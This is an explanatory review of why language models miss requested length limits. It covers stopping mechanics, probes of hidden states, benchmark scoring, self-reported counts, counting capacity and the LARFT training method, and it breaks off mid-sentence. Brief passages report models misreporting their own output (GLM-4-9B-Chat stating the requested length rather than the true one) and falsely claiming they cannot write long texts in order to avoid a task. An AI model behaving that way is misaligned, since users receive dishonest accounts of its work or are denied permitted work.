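# The gap between representing a length limit and keeping to it in language models

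## What does it mean for a model to represent a length limit and to act on it?

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often miss a required length, even though it is among the plainest instructions a user can give. For example, a user may ask for a 200-word summary of a report and get 300 words. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the model may give the right figure, repeat the requested 200, or give some other number.

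It would be natural to expect a model that counts better to miss by less. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four small models to count the words of given texts and found that the models kept to length limits about as badly as before. When the researchers then trained the same models on the limits themselves, however, the ones that had learned to count first ended up doing better than the ones that had not. The paper's name for the first result is the "cognition-action gap". (LARFT, short for Length-Aware Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, is the training method that the paper proposes as a remedy.)

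### How a model writes and how it stops

A model works in tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several. Each token reaches the model as an integer, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these integers are the model's only input. The model therefore cannot see when a page is nearly full.

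So a word limit is set in a unit that the model does not work in. To score a response, Zhang and colleagues convert its tokens back into text and count the words, treating a hyphenated compound or a single Chinese character as one word. The choice of unit can matter a good deal. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, summarise government reports at targets between 100 and 400. It missed by 109 tokens on average when the targets were in tokens, but by only 33 words when they were in words.

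A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it reads everything so far, including the prompt, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and picking it ends the response. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, fills every position after that token with padding.

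Stopping is therefore the same kind of choice as picking the next word, and no separate step sets the length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with older forms of machine learning by trial and error, where the environment usually determines when an attempt ends. An operator can also impose a cutoff, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists among several stopping rules. A cutoff would hold the summary to 200 words by truncating it, probably mid-sentence, and would not show what the model does with an instruction.

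A little arithmetic shows why hitting a limit is hard. Write s(t) for the probability that the model gives to the end-of-sequence token at position t, given that it has not stopped yet. Then the chance that the response ends exactly there is

P(length = t) = s(t) × (1 − s(1)) × (1 − s(2)) × … × (1 − s(t−1)).

If s(t), the probability that the model stops at token t given that it has not stopped earlier, were 1/300 at every position, responses would average 300 tokens, but about two in five would end within the first 150 and roughly one in seven would run past 600. To land near a target reliably, s(t) has to stay close to zero for most of the text and then rise steeply. Where it rises has to depend on both how much the model has written and how much the user wanted. The content also has to reach a natural end near the target, because a model that starts a fifth point at word 195 has no good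 place to stop at word 200.

These stopping habits come from training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, and post-training turns that predictor into an assistant, mostly by two methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts together with finished responses and adjusts its weights, the numbers that define it, so that the tokens of those responses become more probable.
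- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In the LARFT study the length score is 1 − |actual − requested| / requested, with a floor of zero, so 300 words for a 200-word request earns 0.5 and 220 words earns 0.9.

Post-training can change which token a model is most likely to stop with. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) describes a model family whose pretrained and post-trained versions accept the same two stop tokens. The pretrained version puts most of its stopping probability on a general end-of-sequence token, while the post-trained version puts most of it on a token that marks the end of a turn in a conversation.

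### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models in the LARFT study, has 28 layers, and in a model about twice its size each hidden state holds 5,120 numbers. The top layer's hidden state at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token. Information about length must reach that hidden state through these numbers to affect whether the model stops.

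A probe tests whether a model represents length, without changing the model. A researcher collects many responses of known length, saves the hidden state h from a chosen layer and position in each, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to the length. The researcher then checks how well the formula predicts the length of responses not used in the fitting.

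This formula is a linear probe, and it is deliberately simple. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) reason in *How Much is Left?* that a single linear layer is too weak to work out a length from scattered clues, so an accurate prediction means that the hidden state already encoded the length in a simple form. Some other studies use small neural networks as probes, which weakens this inference because the probe itself may compute part of the answer.

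Reading a quantity accurately from a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it or how the model stores it. Gurnee and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the number of characters on the current line of text almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). They then found that the model stores this number along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than along the single straight line that the probe's success might suggest.

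### Four ways of knowing a length

"The model knows the length" can mean at least four things, and the example of the 200-word summary shows how they differ. Each case below isolates one kind of knowledge, though real models presumably have some of each, in varying quality.

The model may encode the requested length, so that its hidden states differ when the prompt asks for 200 words rather than 2,000. This difference may affect its decision to stop. For *LIFEBench*, a benchmark for length instructions whose first author also led the LARFT study, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed only the number in otherwise identical prompts and recorded the probability of the end-of-sequence token. In two of the four models, the probability fell steadily as outputs grew longer, for requests of up to 2,048 words. The other two showed the pattern less clearly, and for very long requests it often reversed.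 A model with only this ability would treat "200 words" as something like "fairly short". It would write less than if asked for 400 words, but could still easily write 300.

Or it may keep a running count, meaning information about how much it has written so far. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, could read a token's position in the output from the early layers, even when the prompt requested no particular length. On this evidence, a model that overruns may still have information about its position, so the lay summary of *LARFT* needs adjusting where it likens such a model to someone who speaks without an eye on the time. At the 200th word of the summary, the hidden state could carry a decent estimate of the position, and the model would still write another hundred words if nothing compared that estimate with the request. The position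 is also measured in tokens, which give only a rough idea of the number of words.

The third possibility is an expected final length. Merzouk and colleagues used a probe to estimate the length of a whole response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response began. Most of their prompts were mathematics problems and quiz questions that set no length, so the probe could not have been reading a copy of the user's number. The estimate is closer to a forecast of the response's length. In our summary example, the forecast might be 300 from the start, accurately predicting a response that breaks the limit.

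Such a forecast cannot be exact when the software draws tokens at random, because the same prompt then produces responses of different lengths. The same researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer a set of school mathematics problems ten times each, and an answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average.

Finally, the model may be able to state a count when asked, which researchers call length awareness. Xiao and colleagues feed a finished summary back to the model that wrote it and ask how long it is, while the *LIFEBench* test has the model append a word count to its own response. A correct answer does not show that the model had the count available while writing, because it can count the finished text afterward. The model may also state a figure without counting at all. GLM-4-9B-Chat, one of the models in *LIFEBench*, reported counts that matched the instruction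 even when its text did not. If asked for 200 words, such a model would report 200 even after writing 300, so it would appear to have perfect length awareness if it happened to write exactly 200.

A model can also, evidently, represent an expected length that it cannot report. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the length of their answers in advance. Probes on the hidden states predicted the lengths far better than the models' own estimates did. For models without post-training, the estimates had almost no relation to the actual lengths, even when the models were given worked examples.

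In at least one task, a model both represents a length limit and acts on it. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, continues text whose lines all break at a fixed width. In one example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51 with its space. The model represents the width, the current count and the remaining room separately, compares the room with the length of the next word, and breaks the line. When the researchers changed the count inside the model, its line-breaking changed accordingly. This is much stronger evidence that the model acts on the count than a probe reading would be. But the result may not carry over to a request for 200 words, because the limit here is only a few dozen characters, the format is common in pretraining text, and the model infers the limit from earlier lines.

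### Action, and the word "cognition"

Acting on a length limit is simpler to define than representing one. We can measure it by comparing the actual length with the requested length, without access to hidden states or the model's self-report. *LIFEBench* calculates the deviation as (actual − requested) / requested, which for the summary is (300 − 200) / 200, or 50% too long. By this measure, a model can comply by luck, or fail to comply despite representing the limit in all four senses.

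The paper uses "cognition" to mean something measurable, which implies nothing about consciousness. A word processor keeps an exact word count, and nobody takes that as a sign of experience. The paper also uses "cognition-action gap" in two ways. An overview figure applies it to models' failure to match their output to the instruction, which amounts to a new name for non-compliance. The results section uses it more narrowly to mean that better counting does not by itself produce better compliance. This narrower meaning is more interesting and worth keeping.

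Even there, Zhang and colleagues treat two of the four senses as one. They describe cognition as the internal representation of length, but they trained the model to state a count. They also attribute poor length control to the absence of such a representation, although their own probes could recover length from a model with no length training, if less accurately than after LARFT. They probed the original model, one trained only on the limits, and one trained with the full method, but not the model trained only to count. The experiment therefore shows that teaching a model to state lengths does little for compliance on its own, but leaves open whether that teaching changed what the hidden states encode.

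## How is obedience to a length limit scored, and how well do models do?

*LIFEBench* tests limits from 16 to 8,192 words, while most earlier benchmarks covered only part of that range. Zhang and colleagues built it from 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open-ended questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries of texts of at least 10,000 words. They wanted tasks that could be done well at almost any length, so the main benchmark leaves out translation, where the length depends largely on the source text.

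Every task appears with 30 different limits. The response must be "equal to", "at most" or "at least" one of ten lengths, which double from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, for Chinese). For example, one prompt asks how to use Git, a tool for managing software code, in at least 1,024 words. The researchers gave the resulting 10,800 prompts to 26 models.

### From deviation to score

The deviation as a share of the requested length works well for a single response and badly for an average. If a model answers two 64-word requests with nothing and with 128 words, the deviations are −100% and +100%, and they average to zero. Absolute values would fix this, but one runaway response could still swamp the rest: 2,000 words in reply to a 16-word request is a deviation of 12,400%. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert each deviation d into a Length Score between 0 and 100. For exact limits the formula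 is

Length Score = 100 × e^(5d) if the response is too short (d < 0)

Length Score = 100 × e^(−2d) if it is exact or too long (d ≥ 0).

Take a 200-word request again. A response of 220 words is 10% too long and scores 100 × e^(−0.2), or about 82. One of 180 words is 10% too short and scores 100 × e^(−0.5), or about 61. The 300-word summary from the previous section would score 37. (The paper's appendix gives 22.3 for a response that is 50% too long, which is what the formula would yield with a 3 in place of the 2.)

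The researchers penalise short responses more than long ones because a user can delete surplus text but has to write whatever is missing. That is reasonable for an essay draft but less so for a form with a hard character limit. Zhang and colleagues give no justification for the exact constants beyond saying, in the published version, that they were "set empirically". The constants matter because they give a response 25% too long the same score as one 10% too short. Close to the target, each percent of excess lowers the score by about 2 points and each percent of shortfall by about 5. A model whose response lengths vary a little would therefore score best by aiming slightly long, so that only about two in seven of its responses fall short.

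A response to an "at most" limit scores 100 unless it exceeds the limit, and a response to an "at least" limit scores 100 unless it falls short. A one-sentence reply to "at most 8,192 words" therefore gets full marks, so a high score on "at most" limits may only mean that a model writes little.

### Results in 2025

On exact limits, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini led with 75.4, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode with 61.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. A model that came in 10% short every time would score 61 and still satisfy many users, so these scores shouldn't be read as percentages of success. Most models were further off than that, however, and 17 of them missed the limit by an average of between 20% and 40%.

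All three leaders are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models follow length instructions best. But the evidence for a general advantage is weaker than the top of the ranking suggests. Thinking mode raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6 points and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, by 5.6, but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, the same company's non-reasoning model.

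The averages also hide a steep fall at long lengths. These are the Length Scores of six models on exact limits:

| Model | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 26.6 |
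| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Part of the drop in the last column is an artefact of output limits. Several models, including Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, could output at most 8,192 tokens. English text usually takes more tokens than words, so these models could not have written 8,192 English words however well they followed instructions. GPT-4o's limit of 16,384 tokens left enough room, but its average deviation at this length was 86%, which corresponds to a response of about 1,150 words.

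Models also do worse on "at least" limits when the limits are long. For limits of up to 512 words, 23 of the 26 models scored above 90, but at 8,192 words 18 of them scored below 40. In a separate test, the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or for roughly a model's advertised maximum where that was lower. Even among the longest tenth of each model's responses, only seven models consistently reached the requested length, all of them from the Claude and Qwen families.

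Some of these failures are what the paper calls "lazy strategies", in which a model obviously stops partway through or refuses by claiming that it cannot write so much, although it can. Such responses become much more common beyond 4,096 words, but at 8,192 they make up only a little over 10% on average, too few to explain most of the shortfall. When GPT-4o averages about a seventh of the requested length, the typical response must be short but end normally. Refusals also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so post-training is not their only source.

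By comparison, models did well on "at most" limits, with 19 of the 26 scoring above 90 and the worst scoring 79.7. But GPT-4o scored 100 for "at most 4,096 words" and 4.1 for "equal to 4,096 words", in both cases probably because it rarely wrote anything near 4,096 words. Most overruns were at limits of 16 or 32 words, where even a brief answer can be too long. This suggests that models in 2025 met long "at most" limits largely because they tended to write less than that anyway.

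### How the choice of measure changes a ranking

Other studies score compliance differently. Some use mean absolute error, the average difference in words (or tokens) between the requested and actual lengths, which Xiao and colleagues found to be 33 words for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This measure treats missing and surplus words alike, but an error of 20 words is 40% of a 50-word request and only 2% of a 1,000-word one. A pass rate is the share of responses that are within some tolerance, or exactly right. LongBench-Write, a benchmark for long outputs that the LARFT study also uses, has a length score that falls in proportion to the ratio between the requested and actual lengths. It reaches zero only when the response is four times as long as requested or a third as long.

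Here is how the measures treat individual responses to a 200-word request:

| Actual length | Absolute error | Within 10%? | *LIFEBench* score | LongBench-Write score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 100 | no | 8 | 50 |
| 180 words | 20 | yes | 61 | 94 |
| 220 words | 20 | yes | 82 | 97 |
| 300 words | 100 | no | 37 | 83 |
| 600 words | 400 | no | 2 | 33 |

A score of 83 is thus good on *LIFEBench* but poor on LongBench-Write. The choice of metric can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose the target is 200 words, and one model always writes 180 while another writes exactly 200 half the time and 300 the other half. The second model scores higher on *LIFEBench*, by 68 to 61, and hits the exact length more often. The first has a lower mean absolute error, 20 words against 50, and is within 10% of the target more often.

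Average absolute deviation and Length Score can rank real models differently. Qwen3-32B had a lower average deviation than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, 19% against 33%, but Claude had the higher Length Score, 61.3 against 57.6. One reason is that Claude sometimes wrote far too much when asked for 16 words. Its average deviation at that length was 131%, which greatly raises its overall average but can lower a bounded score only so far. The other reason is that Length Score penalizes responses more for being too short than for being too long. At 128 words, the models had similar average deviations, 12% for Qwen and 13% for Claude, but scored 62.1 and 77.4. Qwen would have scored at least 78 if all its responses had been too long, so many must have been too short.

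Strict pass rates count near misses as failures. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of instruction that a program can check, including word counts between 40 and 60. A 48-word response to a 50-word request fails her check but earns partial credit of about 0.96. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Across all the instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied everything in a prompt more often than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (39.4% of the time against 24.1%), but Flash-Lite had the higher average partial credit (79.4 against 58.8).

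A more forgiving approach is to score only the median length. Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise 100 research papers in 100 to 1,000 words for *BELLMAN*, a system that shortens responses when servers are busy. They ran each request ten times and fitted a smooth curve to the median lengths. Larger models came closer to the target, and GPT-4o was "already very close". On *LIFEBench*, GPT-4o missed the target by an average of 20% at 512 words and 12% at 1,024. The tasks differ, so the figures need not agree, but medians would hide a good deal of error even on the same task. For example, a model that wrote 100, 200 and 300 words equally often would have a perfect median for a 200-word request.

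*LARFT* describes the *LIFEBench* Length Score as the percentage of responses within an acceptable deviation from the target, but the benchmark's own definition has no tolerance band. The *LARFT* figures probably do come from the original formula, since Zhang is the first author of both papers. Even so, a reader who relies on the description will take a score of 60 to mean that 60% of responses were acceptable.

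The LARFT study also leaves out targets of 4,000 words or more, because its small models cannot produce such long outputs. This restriction is sensible, but it raises scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 37.3 on exact limits in the original results, and 44.4 when the two longest lengths are excluded. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies the benchmark's limits to tokens instead of words, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

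### Compliance in 2026

The leading models of late 2026 do not seem to have public *LIFEBench* scores. The most recent evidence comes mainly from studies that set a length limit, usually a maximum, for some other purpose and recorded how much the models wrote.

The most informative study is about military planning. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, gave 20 models a packet of ten to twelve documents on a fictional crisis and asked for a planning brief with twelve required parts. The prompt stated that the brief "must not exceed 3,000 words" and that the graders would never see anything beyond that point. The researchers recorded how long each brief was before they cut it:

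| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Mean length | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 | 2,146–2,504 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 | 1,482–2,668 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 | 2,247–3,576 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 of 30 | 4,701 | 2,255–8,141 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 | 2,846–7,069 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 | 4,326–6,940 |

Across all 20 models, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) exceeded the cap. Seven models never exceeded it, but only some of those results are evidence of obedience. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit, so the instruction cut its briefs by two-thirds and kept all 50 within a narrow range. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Pro also never exceeded the cap, but they wrote fewer than 1,800 words even without one, so their results are little evidence that they would obey a cap below their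 usual length.

Greater general ability did not guarantee compliance. Claude Opus 5 wrote better briefs than the smaller Sonnet 5 but usually exceeded the length cap, which Sonnet 5 never did. Extra reasoning did not help Gemini 3.8 Flash either. It exceeded the cap in all 30 briefs at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and wrote slightly more as the effort rose.

These overruns are a marked change from the 2025 results, in which no model scored below 79 for a cap of 2,048 words or more. By the same formula, a brief of Gemini 3.8 Flash's average length would score about 22. The change does not show that models have become less obedient. The planning task demands far more content than a typical *LIFEBench* prompt, and many current models will readily write several thousand words, so a long cap now constrains them as it did not constrain GPT-4o. The prompt's request for a "thorough and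 specific" brief also competes with its length limit. Some models may have treated the surplus as harmless because nobody would grade it, though the prompt explicitly told them not to exceed 3,000 words.

Models do better with short caps. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested political and social questions, with caps of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words. Each model's average response length was below the cap at every setting. Individual responses could still have run over, and some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's presumably did, since it averaged 49 words when the cap was 50.

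The paper defines "compliance" as the ratio of the average length to the cap. Grok 4 averaged 280 words under the 1,000-word cap, so it gets the lowest score, 0.28. But a 280-word answer obeys a 1,000-word cap, and whether it is too short depends on the question. The ratio would be a fair measure only if the user had asked for 1,000 words.

The same data do show that models treat a cap partly as a suggestion of how much to write. Without a limit, Grok 4 averaged 181 words, and all eight models wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much under the 1,000-word cap as they did without one. On the planning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average also rose, to 2,090 words, when the prompt mentioned a 3,000-word maximum. Users who set a cap probably don't want it to make responses longer.

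A range is an intermediate case, because a response can miss it on either side. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, asked nine models that accept images to critique photographs in 50 to 150 words. The models' averages ran from 101 words for Kimi K2.6 to about 151 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, with GPT-5.5 at 116. The averages near 150 are weaker evidence of obedience, because the researchers also cut every response off at 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, so a model that ignored the instruction could have produced the same average. Qwen3.5-397B succeeded more clearly, writing 377 words with no limit, 119 when asked for 50 to 150, and 48 when asked for 30 to 60.

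Recent evidence is thinnest for exact targets. Vasileva's word-count test includes newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, but only for targets of about 50 words. Her broader results suggest that models follow an instruction less often when the prompt contains others. With a single instruction, the models' average pass rate was about 72%, and each further instruction reduced the rate to about 92% of its previous value. With eight instructions, models followed any given one only 41% of the time. In ordinary use, length limits usually come with other instructions, so tests that vary only the length may well overstate how often models keep to them.

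## Can models tell how long their own text is?

A model might overrun a limit because it cannot tell how much it has written. The most direct way to check is to ask the model how long its text is. *LIFEBench* and Xiao et al. both did this and found that models with better estimates also tended to keep to limits better, though there are several possible reasons for that.

### Asking for a count at the end of a response

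For the *LIFEBench* self-report experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 60 of the benchmark's tasks and seven limits from 128 to 8,192 words. They told each model to end its response with the number of words it had actually generated "rather than the instructed target", then compared that number with the true count.

Most models wrote too much when the limit was short and too little when it was long. The word counts they reported missed the requested length in the same direction, but by less than the text did. For example, a model might write 300 words for a 200-word request and report 240.

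GLM-4-9B-Chat is the extreme case, because it reported the requested length even when its text was a different length. In the main benchmark, its average deviations for requests of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 words were 54%, 75% and 87%, which correspond to outputs of roughly 1,000 words each time. If it wrote similar amounts in this experiment, it reported three very different counts for texts of about the same length, which no method of counting the text would produce. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model assumes it has complied, so its reports are not evidence that it measures the length of its text.

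The milder pull toward the request in other models is not necessarily a failure to count. Suppose a model has a rough impression of its text's length and also has the request in its prompt. A sensible estimate would combine them:

estimate = w × impression + (1 − w) × request

The weight w on a model's impression of its text's length should be small if that impression is unreliable and the model usually complies with the requested length. If the impression is 300, the request is 200 and w = 0.4, the estimate is 240. GLM-4-9B-Chat behaves as if w were zero. The other models' estimates are pulled toward the request, which suggests that their impressions are rough, but not that they have none.

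The most accurate reports came from o3-mini, both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini's counts were consistently too low. Three of these four models also took the top three places for exact limits in the main benchmark. Zhang and colleagues see a "meaningful relationship" between length awareness and length compliance.

This relationship doesn't by itself show that models can count, because it would also appear if every model simply reported the requested length. A model that wrote 300 words for a 200-word request and reported 200 would be off by 100 in both its text and its report, so models that complied better would also report more accurately. Most models didn't always repeat the requested number, so this probably explains only part of the pattern.

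Reasoning may explain more of it. Zhang and colleagues read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode and found that it drafts a response, counts the words and revises the draft if the length is wrong. This could improve both the text and the model's report of its length, but it helped only partly with short limits and failed with long ones.

### Asking about a finished text

Xiao and colleagues collected 1,000 summaries of government reports from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with random target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. The question did not mention the requested length, so the model could not copy it as its answer.

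For all three models, the estimates' average error rose strongly with summary length. The same happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with words and with sentences. They conclude that models can measure short texts accurately but are much less accurate on longer ones.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks because the errors are absolute. A model that is always 10% off would miss by 10 tokens on a 100-token summary and by 40 on a 400-token one. So rising absolute error doesn't show that the percentage error grows with length, though it matters to a user who can tolerate only a fixed number of extra words.

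Xiao and colleagues also report that length control is "closely correlated" with length estimation. Of the two Qwen3 models, the one that estimated length better also kept closer to the requested lengths. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct estimated word counts much better than token counts, and it also missed its targets by less when they were given in words.

The paper describes poor measurement as "leading to" poor compliance, but its evidence is a correlation across very few comparisons, and other explanations are possible. Qwen3-8B is larger than Qwen3-4B and may simply be better at both tasks. Llama was probably trained on far more texts described by their word count than by their token count, which could help it both estimate word counts and meet word targets. The researchers also found that inserting the true length into the text as the model writes improves compliance, but this is little evidence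 of how the model uses its own estimate. To test whether better counting causes better compliance, researchers have to improve the counting and check whether compliance improves too, as the LARFT study did.

### Why exact counting is hard

A program counts words by keeping a variable and adding one at each new word. A language model receives tokens, so it must first identify which of them begin a new word, and it has no variable for storing the count.

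Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through the same fixed number of layers. Attention moves information between tokens by taking a weighted average of values computed from earlier tokens. An average makes it easier to compute a proportion than a total. For example, if three-quarters of the tokens begin a word, the average is the same whether the text has 100 tokens or 400.

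A model could still use attention to count words. Suppose attention spreads its weight evenly over a marker at the start of the prompt and the k tokens that begin a word. The marker then gets 1/(k + 1) of the weight, so its share falls as the word count rises. But neighbouring counts quickly become hard to tell apart. Going from 10 words to 11 changes the share by about 0.0076, while going from 200 to 201 changes it by only about 0.000025, roughly 300 times less. A model that counted this way would become less accurate as the text got longer. Real models may well use a more elaborate method, and they can also use information about each token's position.

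Chang and Bisk, in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), define counting as matching a number word to the size of a set. Reciting numbers in order is necessary for this but not sufficient. Inductive biases are built-in features that make a model favour some solutions over others. In transformers, the relevant ones concern how the model represents position, and without suitable ones a model does not learn to count beyond the lengths it trained on. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) goes further and assumes that transformers cannot reliably keep an internal word counter.

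However, Dai and Fan (2026) point out in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* that no theoretical result predicts or forbids counting at any given length in commercial models, so they measured it.

### How far models can count exactly

Dai and Fan show a model a string such as "a, a, a, a" and ask how many times the letter occurs. They start with one item and add one at a time. The model may not use tools, and only an exact count is marked correct. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it answers correctly more than half the time.

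The measure began as "stable counting capacity" in May 2026, when Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, tested 126 model variants and accepted average errors of just under 5%. The newer version requires exact answers and covers 205 models. Every model with a conclusive result eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Some models allow the user to turn reasoning on or off:

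| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 |

Among models tested in a single setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, GPT-4o 50, o3-mini 37 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21. Repeated runs of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small gaps mean little. But the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 is far larger, so newer models do not always count further.

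Models fail suddenly, with accuracy typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the model's capacity. The errors also follow a pattern. In one run, 32 of the 47 wrong answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave past its limit were exactly 100 too low. The count does not seem to simply grow less precise with length, so the attention mechanism described above can explain at most part of the failure.

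Reasoning made no difference to the median across 77 models, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical, so a model cannot tie a note such as "50 so far" to a place in the sequence. The words in prose vary, and a model that reasons can copy out a summary and number its words, so it may count further in prose than in a row of identical letters.

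Without reasoning, models may find it harder to count the words in prose than to count identical items. When six open models had to count one kind of item scattered among others, they gave the exact number only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily when all the items were the same. Counting words in prose is more like this mixed task, because only some tokens begin a word.

A model does not need an exact count to come close to a limit. o3-mini can count only 37 identical items, yet it missed 1,024-word requests by just 8% on average in *LIFEBench*. A higher counting capacity does not guarantee compliance either. Claude Opus 5 counts further than Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on or off, but in the military planning study Opus 5 usually exceeded the 3,000-word cap and Sonnet 5 never did. Both models lose an exact count long before 3,000, so Sonnet 5 must have stayed under the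 cap some other way, perhaps by planning a shorter brief.

### Reading a length and tracking it

Measuring a finished text is a different task from tracking length while writing. Xiao and colleagues put the question before the text, so the model can process every word with the question already in its context. When the model writes an ordinary summary, the prompt contains no request for a count, so a good estimate may depend on computation that the model performs only when asked.

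The *LIFEBench* version is somewhat closer to writing, because the model has to produce the text and the count in one response. But the prompt includes the request for a count, which may lead the model to keep track of its length when it otherwise would not. If so, the experiment overstates how much models track their length in normal use.

A model that gives the wrong length for its text may still contain the right information. Merzouk and colleagues could read length information directly from models' hidden states, and Dai and Fan found traces of the count in models that could no longer output it.

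Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment that comes closer to testing tracking. They asked models for texts of 512 to 8,192 words with a marker after every 100 words, then measured the gaps between markers. For short and medium texts, most models kept the gaps close to 100 words. Some became erratic as the requested length grew, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left anywhere from 50 to 800 words between markers. Others, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, stayed precise at every length.

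The markers make the task easier, though, because the model can restart its count at each one and never has to count past 100. Together they also leave a visible record of how much it has written. The analysis included only responses with at least one marker, which leaves out cases where a model ignored the instruction altogether.

Even with these advantages, the results do not closely match compliance with length limits. In the main benchmark, which had no markers, o3-mini missed 8,192-word requests by an average of 66%. Its estimate of its own length may have been poor without the markers, or the estimate may have been fairly accurate and the model stopped early anyway.

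## Does teaching a model to count its words make it keep to a limit?

If models miss limits because they count badly, teaching them to count should remove some of the misses. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four small models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report that counting practice did little on its own but helped as preparation for training on the limits, though both results are less secure than the paper's wording suggests.

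### How the counting task works

The task uses text that a model has already written. Suppose a user asks for 200 words and the model writes 300. The response fails the request, but a program can still count its words exactly. So the researchers discard the request, keep the text, add an instruction to count its words, and train the model to reply "300".

Zhang and colleagues call this hindsight relabelling, after hindsight experience replay, a 2017 technique that turns an agent's failed attempts at one goal into successful examples of something else. The most direct version would edit the request and train the model as if the user had asked for 300 words. They rejected that because the model would learn to reproduce the whole response, and length would be only a small part of what it learned, whereas in the counting task it has only the number to learn.

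Relabelling also avoids a weakness of reinforcement learning, which reinforces responses that score above the average of several responses to the same prompt. If four responses to a 200-word request have 300, 340, 380 and 420 words, their rewards are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Training then makes the 300-word response more probable even though it is 50% too long. Relabelling uses a text's actual word count as its label, which is correct however far the text missed its original limit.

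The quantity that training reduces is the awareness loss:

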